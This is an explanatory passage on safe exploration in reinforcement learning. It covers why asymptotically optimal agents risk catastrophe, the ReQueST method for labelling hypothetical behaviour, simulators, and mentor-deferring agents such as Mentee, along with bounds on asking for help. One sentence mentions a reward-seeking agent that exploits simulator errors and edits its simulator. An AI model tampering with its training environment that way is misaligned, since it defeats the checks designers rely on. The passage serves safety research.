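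The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried a plan 50 times with bad results. Everything it has seen is consistent with an environment in which the 51st attempt would bring maximum reward forever. The agent has to approach optimal performance in that environment too, so it must try again. The same reasoning applies after every later failure. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the chance of destruction is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500.

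One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but he could have ruled it out only by jumping, which an asymptotically optimal agent would have to do.

Thompson sampling, which worked well for choosing comparisons, is one of the methods with this problem. In these general environments it satisfies a slightly weaker form of asymptotic optimality, and a slightly weaker form of the theorem applies. An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs can avoid the problem by ceasing to explore. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always earns 0.5, while a risky one earns nothing until some unknown time, after which it may earn 1 forever. Trying the risky action is worthwhile at the start, when its expected value is 0.59. After it has failed at step 100, another attempt is worth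 at most 0.46, and the agent never tries again. The agent may miss a permanent improvement, but it no longer takes risks that its beliefs do not justify.

The theorem describes an agent that runs forever and cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. It is less relevant to ordinary RLHF, where training ends and people can discard bad text, than to systems that act in the world for long periods and keep experimenting. The lesson for those systems is that designers cannot guarantee both eventually finding the best behaviour and avoiding irreversible harm, unless they can rule out some environments beforehand.

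### Asking about hypothetical behaviour

One way to rule out possibilities is to have people judge behaviour before it happens. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for this called ReQueST. It first learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, then uses these predictions to construct imaginary behaviour. A person labels this behaviour as good, neutral or unsafe, and the method trains an ensemble of reward models on the labels. The agent starts to act on the learned reward only after this process ends.

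ReQueST constructs four kinds of behaviour for people to judge:

- behaviour on which the reward models disagree
- behaviour with a high predicted reward, which exposes overrated actions
- behaviour with a low predicted reward, which adds examples of danger
- behaviour unlike anything labelled before

Searching for examples with high predicted reward serves the same purpose as judging an optimised policy's outputs, without running the policy in the real environment. Searching for examples with low predicted reward provides labels that ordinary retraining rarely collects.

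Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on handwritten digits, a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game. In the navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time, and their reward models did not learn to recognise any unsafe states.

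The method still needs real experience to learn how the environment behaves. In the experiments, this experience came from policies that acted at random, but acting at random near a cliff or a patient would be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations by experts instead. But demonstrations that avoid all danger may leave the system unable to predict dangerous situations.

An imaginary example is also only as informative as the predictions used to generate it. If the model of an energy grid leaves out how one failure triggers another, loosening the safety limits will look harmless, and a careful judge may label it good. ReQueST has a setting that controls how realistic the examples must be. If it is too low, people may see sequences that make no sense to them, and if it is too high, they never see the unusual cases that matter most.

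A hand-built simulator avoids some of this risk because mistakes made in it do no real harm, so a system can make as many as it needs. Cohen and colleagues list simulation among the established approaches and give driving as an example. But the simulator covers only the dangers its designers included, and a system that searches hard for reward may find policies that work only because of the simulator's errors. It may even edit the simulator, as the agent in the energy-grid example does.

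### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot for a flying task or a surgeon for an operation. Their agent, Mentee, asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from watching. Otherwise it follows the plan it believes is best.

They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its rate of asking falls to zero. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If it kept asking at a steady rate, it would have to keep expecting to learn something, and the total it expected to learn would exceed that amount. The proof assumes Mentee considers the mentor's actual policy possible from the start.

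The test of Mentee used a 10 × 10 grid, where about a fifth of the squares held traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also outperformed the mentor, and handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of steps.

Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but its other actions have no such guarantee. When it follows its own plan, it may generalise badly from what it has seen and fall into a trap. Cohen and colleagues think letting a mentor veto dangerous actions is better when the mentor can recognise them. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and they might not recognise the danger if a system proposed one.

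In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set a stricter goal. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs over all rounds. Small risks therefore compound, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

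Normally, a learning algorithm only needs its average loss per round to shrink towards zero, even if its total loss keeps growing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that when mistakes can be catastrophic, the total loss relative to the mentor must itself shrink towards zero as the number of rounds increases. An extra 1/√T risk of catastrophe in each of *T* rounds would meet the usual standard, but with 10,000 rounds that is a 1% risk per round, which makes catastrophe almost certain.

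Plaut and colleagues prove that in general any algorithm either keeps asking for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a system could learn in the ordinary setting, where there is no risk of catastrophe, they give an algorithm whose shortfall relative to the mentor and rate of asking for help both approach zero. As with adaptive comparisons, success depends on structure that lets the system apply what it learned in one situation to another.

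These guarantees are all relative to the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe, an agent that matches the mentor may do so too. Mentors are also least useful for the tasks that make consequentialist objectives attractive, because no mentor can demonstrate an undiscovered cure for cancer. Mentee can go beyond its mentor, but only by following plans without a safety guarantee. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues knew of no stronger guarantee for general environments that did not also lead to the agent's destruction or incapacitation.
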